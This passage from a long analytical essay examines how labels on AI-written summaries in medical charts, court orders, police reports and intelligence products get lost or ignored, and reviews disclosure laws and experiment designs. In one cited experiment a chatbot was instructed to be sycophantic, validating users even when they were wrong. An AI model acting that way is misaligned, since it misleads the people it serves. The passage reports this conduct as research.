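These figures are invented, but they show where improvements would help. Attaching a label to every summary would raise the result only from 12 to 12.6 percent, while doubling the share of remembered labels that doctors use would raise it to 24 percent. Multiplying the figures works only if each one is a share of the cases that passed the previous stage. The 60 percent, for example, has to be measured among doctors who noticed the label, not all doctors.

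At the fifth stage, the label is copied into the next record. If the doctor has to do this by hand, and does so in a fifth of the cases in which she used the label, about 2 percent of the labels reach that record. Software that moves a machine-readable label along with the text could carry over nearly all of them, including those she never noticed.

If a summary omits a fact, that fact has no label of its own that could be lost later. *One note in three* (2026), a study of three AI scribes (programs that write notes from consultations), describes a consultation in which the clinician was prescribing a drug and asked about allergies. The patient answered, but the note did not mention allergies.

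### Reading the summary before the source

A reader can notice a label and still let the text below it shape her first impression. *First Impressions* tested how reading order affected 278 American adults' ratings of four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash. Everyone read the product description first. Half then read an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four actual reviews, and the other half read the reviews before the summary. They rated each product on a five-point scale after every step. The researchers edited the summaries to be clearly positive or negative, so that some agreed with the reviews and others contradicted them.

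According to the study's statistical model, the summary shifted opinions of the product by about 0.89 points when participants read it first, but by only about 0.39 points when they had already read the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the two conflicted, participants sided more with the reviews, so reading the reviews could correct a first impression from the summary.

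Participants also sometimes misjudged what had influenced their ratings. In about 28 percent of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had changed their rating more. They made the opposite mistake in about 5 percent.

This measure may exaggerate how much participants relied on summaries without realizing it. If someone reads a negative summary and then four negative reviews, the summary changes her rating first and leaves little for the reviews to change. She could reasonably say that the reviews were more helpful, because they convinced her that the summary was right. Even so, the result casts doubt on warning labels, because these participants already said they trusted the summaries less than the reviews, and a label that made them more skeptical might not have reduced the summaries' influence.

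Professionals may be better placed than these shoppers in some ways and worse placed in others. A doctor knows far more about antibiotics than most people know about cameras, and she is responsible for a real patient, while the participants were choosing products for an imaginary friend. But the experiment showed everyone the reviews, whereas a doctor has to open the chart herself, and the difference she needs to find may be one missing word rather than a flat contradiction.

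The obvious countermeasure is to show the source before the summary, which the experiment tested directly on shoppers. Some professionals already work in this order, such as asylum officials who interview the claimant themselves before reading the summary. A doctor can't read a whole chart first without losing the time the summary was meant to save, but software could show her the original wording of a few critical entries, such as allergies, above the summary. *First Impressions* did not test this compromise.

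### Remembering the text but not the label

Source monitoring is how people work out where a memory came from. They use details such as where they were at the time and how much effort the thought took. When they can't tell sources apart from those details, they rely on weaker clues, such as how familiar the idea feels.

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested how well people remember what came from AI. They asked 184 people for ideas on problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then for a sentence about each idea. Participants worked alone on some ideas and sentences and used a chatbot for others. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and said whether they had come up with the idea behind each one alone or with AI.

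| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea's source |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% |

Participants who had put a chatbot's idea into their own words did worse than the 50 percent that guessing would give. They usually claimed the idea as their own. One reason may be that the memory test showed only the sentence, so someone who recognized her own wording could easily have assumed that the idea was hers too. Participants also overestimated how accurate their memories were.

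Similarly, a doctor who reads "penicillin allergy" in an AI summary and writes "avoid penicillins" in her own note may believe a week later that she found the allergy in the chart. The comparison is imperfect because the participants were inventing ideas, not reading about a patient, and had no labels to remind them.

Zindulka and colleagues point to one alternative to memory, HaLLMark, a writing tool that records the writer's prompts and the AI's contributions. Their experiment measured memory without such a tool, so it shows why one might be useful but not how well one works.

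#### The sleeper effect

People can also remember a message after they have stopped connecting it with the reason to doubt it. Psychologists call this delayed rise in persuasion the sleeper effect. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) traces the idea to research on American soldiers in the Second World War. Carl Hovland and his colleagues compared the opinions of soldiers who had seen an army propaganda film with those of soldiers who had not, either five days or nine weeks after the film. Their opinions differed more after nine weeks.

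Hovland first proposed that the soldiers had forgotten the untrustworthy source. But in later experiments, people could still name such a source when asked. He and Walter Weiss therefore suggested that people remember both the message and its source, but that the connection between them weakens. Similarly, a doctor might know that her hospital's summaries come from AI but not think of that when she remembers the allergy.

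Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988) noted in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* that other researchers had great difficulty reproducing the effect. In their own experiments, it appeared mostly when the warning came after the message. They proposed that the message and the warning both lose influence over time, but that the warning loses it faster if people receive it last.

Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. On average, people who had received a warning became more persuaded over time by 0.08 standard deviations. People who had never seen the message changed by the same amount, so there was no real delayed increase overall. But persuasion did rise, by about 0.25 standard deviations, when the warning came after the message and readers were able and motivated to think about it. Both conditions would be met when a professional carefully reads a summary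 with a label at the bottom.

The sleeper effect was larger when the warning had initially canceled most of the message's influence. Authorship labels rarely do that. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, for example, the AI label hardly changed how persuasive a message was, so the message had little influence to regain. The sleeper effect is therefore a greater risk for stronger labels, such as "this summary failed its check against the chart".

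These findings support putting a label above the text and repeating it at the time of the decision. Herbert Kelman and Hovland tested repetition in 1953 by reminding some people of the untrustworthy source just before measuring their opinions again. Agreement with the message fell by 0.21 standard deviations among those reminded and rose by 0.11 among the others, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

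For the invented patient, the prescribing screen could show "Penicillin allergy: from an unchecked AI summary" when the doctor orders an antibiotic, so she would no longer have to remember the label. In the earlier calculation, this change alone would raise the share of labels that play a part in the decision from 12 to 20 percent.

### Copying the text without the label

A summary often becomes part of another document. Stanford researchers measured how often this happened in a pilot of an AI tool called MedAgentBrief at a hospital unit in California. From August to October 2025, the tool drafted a summary of each patient's hospital stay every night and emailed it to the patient's physician. The 11 physicians could use, edit or ignore the drafts. They used AI text in the final note for 57 percent of 384 discharges, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician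 burnout* (2026).

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model wrote the drafts. It starts with the admission note and the latest progress note, then works through the other notes in order, tagging each statement it adds with its source note. A final step checks for unsupported claims and links each tag to the full note. But the drafts reached physicians by email, and a physician who pastes a paragraph into the discharge summary keeps the links only if she pastes them too and the record system accepts them. The 57 percent is therefore how often labels were at risk of being lost, not how often they were lost.

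Physicians rated 100 of the unedited drafts for safety. They saw no potential for harm in 88, a potential for mild harm in 11 and likely moderate harm in one. They reported omissions in 25 drafts, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes the draft rated for moderate harm. The draft mentioned that the patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but not that the nine-day treatment was complete and that the oral drug was a preventive measure for an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers later judged that the draft posed no risk.

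TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* quotes researchers who found that drafts sometimes failed to convey doubt about a diagnosis or mention competing diagnoses. Some of these omissions resembled the missing word "unconfirmed". The researchers said the omissions were "identifiable during physician review" and did not change immediate treatment decisions.

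That is reassuring about the omissions physicians reported, but they could not report any they missed. The reviewers were also treating the patients, an advantage that later readers lack. A family doctor who receives the final note has never seen the ward records. If the links are gone, she can't easily check whether a diagnosis was ever in doubt.

Copying was common in medical records long before AI. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) examined 435,797 notes from 1998 to 2025 and classified 37 percent of the text in progress notes and 22 percent in discharge summaries as copied. *CARE* (2026) found that about 20 percent of sentences repeated earlier text from the same hospital stay, and that 484 of 500 stays contained at least one repeat. An AI sentence that enters a chart can therefore spread the same way. If each copy has a 50 percent chance of keeping the label,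 then after three successive copies the full sentence remains but has only a one in eight chance of still being labeled.

The record system can counter this by tracking where text came from. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction* used such data to identify copied passages, but warns that the data may be missing for notes from other institutions or text drafted outside the record system. Emailed drafts like those in the Stanford pilot fall into the second group. Stanford switched off MedAgentBrief in April 2026 in favor of a similar tool from its record-system supplier. A tool inside the record system could make tracking easier if the supplier designs it to keep the labels.

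Hospitals can also restrict copying. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) cites a study that linked limits on copy-and-paste to better inpatient care. The link doesn't prove that the limits improved care, and a doctor could still retype "penicillin allergy".

A third option is to store the supporting passage with every fact, so that copying the fact also copies the passage. This takes a lot of space. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) describes a record in which the extracted fact "COVID-19" came with 2,660 characters of source text, about 240 times its own length. A link to the source note would take less space, but the next hospital could follow it only if it had access to the original record.

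### Signing an AI draft

An AI-drafted discharge summary becomes a physician's note when a physician signs it. If Dr. Adams signs a draft that includes "penicillin-allergic", the next reader sees her name and has no reason to think a model wrote it. Some legal rules exempt AI-written text from disclosure requirements once a person has reviewed it.

Changing the name attached to a text can make the same words more credible. In the first experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated advice higher when they thought it came from another radiologist than when identical advice was labeled as coming from AI. This advantage might grow with time. *How People Can Become Persuaded by Weak Messages Presented by Credible Communicators* (Albarracin, Kumkale and Vento, 2017) describes a second kind of sleeper effect, in which weak arguments from a credible source become more persuasive later. If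 this also happens with clinical notes, a poorly supported allergy entry could gain credibility over time because a respected doctor signed the note.

A signature can also add evidence. If Dr. Adams asked the patient about the rash and he described hives and swelling within minutes of a dose, her account is better evidence than the original entry, and it hardly matters that a model first wrote "penicillin allergy". But her signature looks the same whether she questioned the patient or only clicked a button.

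The countermeasure is to record the author and approver separately. HL7's Provenance record, which the two German practices already use, can do this. But the next doctor may not look at it, so the note itself should include the most important part: "Penicillin allergy suggested by AI summary. I have not asked the patient or checked the chart."

### Summarizing the record again

Suppose the hospital's software summarizes the same chart a month later. The model receives both the original entry about the rash and Dr. Adams's signed note, "penicillin-allergic". Without a label, it may treat them as two sources that agree and give more weight to the newer, more definite one.

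Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested how later models handle doubtful statements that AI has added to a record. They used records of 300 hospital stays that predate language models. In each test, a model rewrote a passage from one of the notes. The researchers then made a second version that also mentioned a possible diagnosis with no basis in the record. Another model summarized both versions, so any difference between the summaries came from the added diagnosis.

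The unsupported diagnosis entered the new summary in 24.6 percent of cases when it was related to the patient's main illness and in 16.1 percent when it was not. For five other models, the rates ranged from 5.8 to 31.2 percent for related diagnoses and from 2.5 to 23.9 percent for unrelated ones. Standard measures of summary quality did not reveal the problem.

Encouragingly, the models almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility and presented it as confirmed in at most 0.6 percent of cases, so a model can summarize another model's text without losing the uncertainty. But a diagnosis marked as uncertain can still do harm. A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged 14 of the added diagnoses truly unsupported. Seven of these had reached the new summary, and he thought five of the seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

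Distortions can also accumulate over many rounds. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. One news item was about a truck driver fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. After 100 rounds through Thai, it was about a small car that received compensation after colliding with a rock, and it included an explosion. With one of the models, news texts lost accuracy more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. A medical chart is unlikely to go through 100 rounds, and translation differs from summarizing, so the experiment is better evidence that errors accumulate than of how fast they would accumulate in a hospital.

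Mohamed and colleagues found that stricter prompts and more predictable word choice reduced the drift but did not eliminate it. A hospital can avoid some of it by always summarizing the original notes instead of earlier summaries. A second experiment by Liu and colleagues modestly supports this approach. When they inserted AI summaries of earlier notes into the records, later summaries became slightly but consistently worse. Copied human text of the same length did little harm. Human notes that a model had only reworded made no measurable difference, so the cause was the content of the AI summaries rather than their style.

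Software could use authorship labels to leave earlier AI summaries out of a model's input, but only if the labels remain after the text is copied and signed. The filter would work best for summaries that the hospital stores separately. Dr. Adams's note is harder to filter because it may combine a sentence from an AI summary with what the patient told her that morning. If the software excludes the whole note, the next summary will omit her findings as well as the doubtful allergy.

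## Duties to disclose and to check

Once Dr. Adams signs the note that says "penicillin-allergic", she is responsible for it, whether or not a model wrote part of it. Rules on AI can add three duties. The first is to tell the reader, in this case the next doctor, that the allergy came from an AI summary. The second is to tell the person affected, in this case the patient. The third is to check the chart, where she would find the word "unconfirmed".

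A rule can impose any one of these duties without the others. Telling a patient that a model summarized his chart doesn't make him safer if nobody checks the summary against the chart, and a doctor who checks it carefully may never tell anyone that a model wrote it. Under some laws, checking the summary removes the duty to give notice.

### Medical software and messages to patients

US law treats software that supports clinical decisions as a medical device unless it meets four conditions, which Congress set in 2016. The fourth is that the software must be intended to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets this condition in its nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

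The test requires the software's maker to make a check possible, but it doesn't require the doctor to carry one out. The FDA recommends that developers identify the information the software needs and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. It also recommends that the output show what is missing or unexpected in a patient's data. A summary designed this way would have shown the San Diego physicians that it covered only two notes.

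The FDA lists patient summaries, such as discharge papers, among the functions that can meet the third condition, which concerns support for a professional's decisions. But the agency does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis. It adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations, a claim that the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues partly supports.

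Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still hasn't explained which decisions are time-critical. Software that summarizes a chart for next week's appointment probably avoids regulation as a device, but the same software might not if the summary is for an emergency physician. The test also depends on the kind of decision, not on how much time the doctor actually has. One of the FDA's examples of acceptable software assumes that the professional has enough time to understand the guidelines behind a recommendation, but a family doctor with a full waiting room may not.

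Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024), a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health must tell them so and explain how to reach a human. The notice must appear at the top of a letter or email and stay on screen throughout an online chat. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

Any message that a licensed provider has "read and reviewed" is also exempt from the notice requirement. The law does not define a review or specify what the provider must compare the message with. In the experiment by Biro and Ratwani, physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty AI drafts they read. If the patients had been real and in California, those messages could have gone out with errors and without a notice, because a physician had read each one. The law also covers only what patients receive. A doctor who uses an AI chart summary to treat a patient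 does not have to notify the patient under this law, and the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) confirms that the state's Medical Practice Act doesn't require notice either.

A newer California law comes closer to a duty to check. The governor signed AB 1979 on September 30, and it should take effect in January. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), requires clinics to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when AI output informs care. The April version was stricter. According to the Medical Board of California, it would have required clinics to ensure that professionals actually exercised such judgment and that no clinical decision rested solely on the software. It also counted communication between professionals when handing off a patient as a clinical decision, so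 it would have covered many summaries.

The final law covers AI "analysis" that aids diagnosis or treatment, but exempts documentation that involves no professional judgment. A chart summary could be covered or exempt. The law's strength is that it places the duty on the clinic, which decides how many patients a doctor sees and therefore how much time she has to check.

### Court filings and judges' orders

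Lawyers had a duty to check long before AI. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a document certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into its facts and law. Courts have punished lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot invented. *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, by Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, cites sanctions against New York lawyers in 2023 and a case in 2025 involving one of the country's largest firms. The 2023 case made national news, so the 2025 case suggests that the threat of sanctions doesn't deter every lawyer.

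Some judges have added a duty to disclose. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, ordered lawyers to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person had checked whatever it drafted. The federal appeals court that covers Texas considered a similar rule but decided in June 2024 not to adopt it, and reminded lawyers that they were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings.

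Relying on that responsibility works unusually well for invented citations, because anyone can look up a case and find that it doesn't exist, and the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to try. It is much harder to catch a summary that omits one witness's hesitation, though an opponent who attended the trial might notice. When the summary is of a hospital chart, there is no opposing lawyer to look for errors.

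Judges have made the same mistakes. In October 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi, acknowledged in letters to the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee that their staff had used AI on orders that contained serious errors. An intern had used ChatGPT in one case, and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the other. Both judges said the drafts had gone onto the public docket before their chambers' usual review, and both withdrew the orders after lawyers in the cases noticed the problems.

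Rodriguez, the Texas judge who tested Merlin, avoids this risk by not using AI to draft the orders he files. In *Judging AI* he describes opening the links to the record when one of Merlin's summaries "seemed a bit shallow". That is a sensible way to find more detail but a poor way to find errors, because a detailed statement can still be wrong.

### Police reports with a label, a signature and a first draft

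California's rule for police reports is the most complete of those considered here. The California Legislature's *Penal Code section 13663*, which came from a bill known as SB 524, applies when software drafts an officer's report from camera footage or dictation. Each police agency must have a policy that requires:

- a statement that AI wrote the report "either fully or in part", with the name of the program
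- the officer's signature, verifying that he reviewed the report and that its facts are true

The agency must also keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the program and which footage it drew on.

The statement alone isn't very informative, because it is the same whether AI wrote the entire report or one paragraph. The first draft shows which parts the AI wrote. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that supported the bill, argues that without the draft, defense lawyers and judges could not tell the officer's words from the program's, and an officer could lie about which were his. Suppose a report includes the phrase "reached toward his waistband" about the suspect. If the phrase is in the first draft, the defense can ask whether the officer remembers seeing this or only left the phrase in. If the officer added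 it, the defense can ask why the program didn't get it from the footage.

The draft shows what the officer changed, but not whether he watched the footage again before he signed. By signing, he attests that the facts are true, but he may have verified them from memory. A defense lawyer can still use the record of footage to find the video and compare it with the report. The law requires agencies to keep these records but does not itself entitle a defendant to see them. The law also does not cover other police summaries, such as a digest of old case files that a detective reads before an interview.

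### Sources in intelligence reports

US intelligence agencies have detailed rules on telling readers about sources, most of which predate language models. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, issued both main directives in January 2015.

*Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires analysts to add a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or when a judgment, an estimate or a level of confidence depends on one. ODNI's *ICD 203* directs analysts to identify the sources and methods behind their judgments and to describe anything that affects a source's quality, such as its accuracy or completeness. Under a related ODNI directive, *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017), readers should also be able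 to find and retrieve the sources.

ICD 203 and ICD 206 require more than most medical summaries provide, but an analyst's endnotes may not show that she relied on an AI summary. Suppose she reads a model's summary of ten field reports and bases a judgment on two of them. She cites the two reports, as ICD 206 requires, but not the summary, so her endnotes look the same as if she had read both reports in full. One could argue that ICD 203 requires her to mention the summary because it is part of her method, but the directive was not written with that case in mind.

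Federal News Network reports that ODNI signed a newer standard on December 2, 2024 for citing public and commercial data, including services that use AI. According to Pangea Research's *Sourcing for OSINT*, the new standard covers how analysts should document their use of an AI tool, which the two older directives don't. Because it covers open-source and commercial information, it would not obviously apply to a model that condenses an agency's own secret reports, which are the ones a policymaker is least able to look up. The NGA's "machine-generated" template does disclose such processing to readers, but it is one agency's practice.

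### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act contains the broadest disclosure duties. They took effect on August 2, 2026, but a law passed shortly before then postponed other duties. The dates below come from Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

| Date | Duties that begin to apply |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | Most of Article 50, including labels on some published text |
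| December 2, 2026 | Machine-readable marks on the output of generative systems that were on the market before August 2 |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, originally due in August 2026 |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

Article 50 requires organizations to label AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Under the European Commission's July guidelines (2026), text is "published" if an indeterminate and fairly large number of unrelated people could read it. A patient chart summary, a judge's bench memo and a digest of an asylum interview do not meet that test. The labeling duty therefore covers almost no AI summaries that professionals use to make decisions about one person, although it could cover a public health agency's summary of research.

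Even published text is exempt if it has undergone human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. This resembles California's exemption for reviewed messages, but the Commission interprets it more strictly. Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains that the reviewer needs relevant competence, that a cursory sign-off doesn't count, and that a substantive AI edit after the review ends the exemption. A voluntary code of practice also calls for documented workflows as evidence that a review took place. These interpretations are not binding, but a company that ignores them will have to justify its own approach to a regulator.

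The rule on machine-readable marks could cover private summaries, because it applies to the companies that provide generative systems whether or not anyone publishes the output. It exempts tools that don't substantially alter their input, which might include software that only copies sentences from a chart but probably not a model that rewrites 50 pages as five lines. Even where the rule applies, a doctor would not see the mark, because it is meant for software to detect. The code also excuses texts of under 200 tokens (about 150 words) from watermarking, and many summaries are shorter than that.

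The Act's rules for high-risk systems, postponed until December 2027, matter more for the people whom summaries describe. They require human oversight that takes automation bias into account, and they require organizations to tell people when such a system helps to make decisions about them. High-risk systems include those that help officials examine asylum claims or help judges research facts and law. A summarizing tool might be exempt, however, because the Act makes an exception for some systems that perform only a preparatory task.

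Sorted by duty, the rules differ a good deal even within one state.

| Rule | Tell the reader | Tell the person affected | Check the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's review test | Maker describes inputs and method | No | Maker enables a check |
| California AB 3030 | No | Yes, unless a provider reviewed the message | No |
| Rule 11 | No | No | Reasonable inquiry |
| California SB 524 | Yes | No separate notice | Officer verifies the facts |
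| ICD 203 and ICD 206 | Sources and their quality | No | Not part of the sourcing duty |
| EU label for published text | Yes, unless a person reviewed it and someone is responsible | No | No |

No rule in the table would make Dr. Adams write that she had not compared the allergy with the chart.

### Whether a signature makes a label unnecessary

Many professionals think these disclosure rules are misguided. They argue that a doctor who signs a note is responsible for every word in it, whatever tool she used. Nobody expects her to disclose that a resident wrote the first draft, or expects a judge to credit the clerk who summarized the testimony. A label could even do harm by letting the doctor blame the AI. The appeals court took a similar position on AI in legal filings.

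The argument is sound about who is responsible. Under SB 524, the officer has to sign for the facts on a page that also names the program, so a label need not weaken that responsibility. But the argument makes a label unnecessary only if the signer can and does check the text, and later readers need nothing beyond her name.

#### Being able to check

A lawyer can look up each case in a brief in a few minutes. A doctor who wants to be sure that a summary omits nothing important has to review the chart, and Kahl and colleagues cite a figure of more than five minutes per patient for that. A doctor who signs 15 summaries a day would need at least 75 minutes to check them all, and her signature makes her liable for errors she had no time to find.

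The FDA accepts a version of this point when it refuses to count on independent review in urgent decisions. AB 1979 offers a partial remedy by requiring clinics to protect their doctors' ability to judge independently. A hospital that wants to rely on signatures could likewise set aside the 75 minutes.

#### Actually checking

Being answerable probably makes people more careful, but not careful enough to do without other safeguards. The physicians who sent faulty drafts to patients were in an experiment, whereas Judges Neals and Wingate were answerable for the faulty orders they issued in real cases.

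Nielsen and colleagues describe a court in Shenzhen, China, where judges decided the outcome first and then had a language model write the justification. The model's arguments always supported the decision, so a judge who reviewed them could easily overlook an error that agreed with what she already thought. The researchers concluded that this could happen even when judges are accountable for the review. This differs from anchoring on a summary, because the judge has made up her mind before the model writes anything. A doctor who already suspects a penicillin allergy may also be quick to approve a draft that confirms it.

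The California legislator behind AB 1979 made a similar argument, that a human in the loop is "not a panacea", citing a 2023 experiment in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73 to 62 percent when they had support from a systematically biased model. The clinicians made the final diagnoses, so the fall means they did not filter out all of the model's errors.

#### Later readers

If something goes wrong, an investigator can use the signature on a summary to find out whom to ask. But Dr. Adams's signature alone doesn't help the next doctor decide tonight whether to order penicillin.

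Disclosure can also let readers test the reasoning. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, had to consider whether the word "landscaping" in an insurance policy covered the installation of an in-ground trampoline. He asked chatbots what the word ordinarily meant and described the exercise in a separate opinion, though the answers did not affect the outcome. Because he disclosed the exercise, Nielsen and colleagues could examine the method, and they argue that it was less robust than it looked and poorly documented.

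The best reply to these arguments is that people also sign drafts by residents and clerks without checking them, and that physicians' own summaries contain errors. But a reader can call the resident and ask what "penicillin allergy" was based on, and the resident may remember. A model's later explanation would be newly generated text, not a memory of writing the summary. And if the next doctor needs to know whether anyone opened the chart to check an AI summary, she needs to know it about a resident's draft too, which is an argument for putting review status on every summary, including those that people write.

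Supporters of the signature are right that a "Written by AI" label adds little to a signed note, since experiments have found that such labels seldom change professionals' decisions. A preserved first draft and a record of the sources, both included in the police law, are more useful, as is a statement of what the signer compared.

### The cost of admitting AI use

Anyone writing rules that depend on honest disclosure has to consider how disclosure harms the person who makes it. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, measured this harm among 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins hospitals in Baltimore. Each clinician read about a physician who assesses a patient with diabetes and recommends a new drug. The recommendation was always the same, but in different versions the physician used no generative AI, used it as the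 main tool for the decision, or used it to verify a decision.

| Average rating of the physician | No AI | AI to verify | AI as main tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill (out of 7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Competence (out of 7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Patient's care experience (out of 5) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

Clinicians rated the physician more than two points lower for skill when the physician relied on AI. The same clinicians rated generative AI as somewhat useful for making assessments accurate, at 4.30 out of 7, and a version customized for their institution as more useful, at 4.96. They evidently thought a good doctor could benefit from the tool but thought less of one who relied on it.

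The raters may have been fair. Yang and colleagues note that a doctor who consults AI first may find it harder to consider alternatives, so forming her own view before she asks is probably better practice. The experiment has clear limits. Participants chose to respond to an invitation sent to about 4,000 people, and another 123 began the survey without finishing it. It ran in August and September 2024, when far fewer physicians used AI, so the penalty may have shrunk since. The scenario involved a treatment decision, and colleagues may object less to an AI chart summary.

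The experiment also did not test whether doctors hide their use of AI, but its results give them a reason to. Suppose labels are voluntary and AI helped write 60 of a hospital's 100 notes. If doctors label all 60, readers can trust that the other 40 are human work. If they label only 20, AI helped write half of the 80 unlabeled notes. A missing label is then no longer a reliable sign of human authorship, and only the doctors who disclosed their use of AI bear the penalty.

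In the ratings, a physician who said she had used AI only to verify her decision recovered 1.20 of the 2.14 points lost for skill, or 56 percent. A doctor who started from the AI's draft and then looked it over therefore has a reason to call this verification, which is only half true. Laws that exempt reviewed text strengthen that incentive, because the same claim also removes the requirement to notify the patient.

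If software attached the label automatically, doctors could not choose whether to disclose their use of AI. Every AI-assisted note would carry a label, so disclosure would no longer single out honest doctors. If most of a hospital's notes were labeled, readers could infer little from a label about any one doctor's skill. It is harder to record automatically whether a doctor reviewed a note, but a log of which notes each doctor opened would at least make it riskier to claim a review falsely, and it would give doctors who did review their notes some evidence of it.

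## How to test whether a label reaches the decision

A log of opened notes can't show whether a label led Dr. Chen to open them or changed what she prescribed. Asking doctors is quick and cheap, but their answers may not show whether the label affected their decisions. In several experiments, people's opinions of an AI text changed while their decisions stayed the same.

### Why ratings are not enough

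Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The chatbot was instructed to be sycophantic, meaning that it treated whatever the person had done as justified. Participants saw either no label, a banner that said only that the chatbot was AI, or a banner warning that it might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". For some participants, the warning also included a sentence about the harm this can do.

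The plain AI banner had no detectable effect. The explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but they did not reliably change how right people felt they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship. A hospital that measured only trust would have concluded that the warnings worked.

The experiment doesn't rule out a small but useful effect from the explicit warnings. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that an effect below 0.15 standard deviations would be too small to matter, and the margin of error for these warnings on how right people felt extended to a benefit of about 0.2.

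Ratings can also differ without any difference in decisions. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot, another person or nobody. They rated the chatbot more trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not vary between the groups.

People's confidence in their own checking is not a reliable guide either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes made errors without any visible sign of failure. Participants who missed these errors were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some saw evidence of the error but misread it.

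Ratings are still useful for finding out whether a label is clear or annoying, and Parambath and colleagues used them this way for source links.

### Crossing the label with planted errors

A proper test varies both whether readers see the label and whether the summary is accurate or contains an error that the researchers planted. The simplest version of this factorial design has four combinations. The table shows invented results for doctors who choose a treatment after reading a chart summary.

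| Correct decisions | Accurate summary | Faulty summary |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 90% | 50% |
| Label | 89% | 60% |

The researchers need to define a correct decision before the test, for example by having a panel read each full chart. They should also prepare an accurate and a faulty summary of every case and assign them at random, so that the faulty summaries don't fall mostly on the hardest cases. Gaube and colleagues did this with their X-rays.

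The people who score the decisions shouldn't know which participants saw a label. In the Scout trial, Gao and colleagues removed names from the participants' work and put it into one template, because differences in formatting could have revealed who had used the tool. In a label test, scorers would also need a copy of the work without phrases such as "according to the AI summary".

Showing each doctor labels on all summaries or on none is usually best, because a doctor who sees "not checked" on some summaries may assume that somebody has checked the rest. But if the hospital plans to label only its unchecked summaries, it also needs to test how doctors respond to that contrast, so each doctor should see both labeled and unlabeled summaries.

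*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* found that false source labels distorted readers' judgments, so the label's accuracy is also worth varying. To measure how much harm false reassurance does, a test of review-status labels could put "checked against the chart" on some of the faulty summaries, since real reviewers also miss errors.

#### The selective effect

The selective effect is the label's effect on correct decisions when the summary is wrong, minus its effect when the summary is right. In the table, the label adds 10 percentage points on faulty summaries and takes away 1 point on accurate ones:

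10 − (−1) = 11 points

A selective effect of zero would mean the label made the same difference to both. It might have made no difference, or it might have led doctors to open the chart and improved both equally.

A large selective effect isn't necessarily good. Suppose a label makes doctors reject both faulty and accurate summaries 20 percentage points more often. Their rate of correct decisions would rise by 20 points on faulty summaries and fall by 20 on accurate ones. That gives a selective effect of 40 points, even though the doctors are no better at telling the two apart. Researchers should publish both effects as well as the difference between them.

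### The net value of a label

Whether the gain is worth the loss depends on how often summaries are faulty. If *e* is the share of faulty summaries, *g* the gain in correct decisions on them and *c* the loss on sound ones, the label's net value is:

V = e·g − (1 − e)·c

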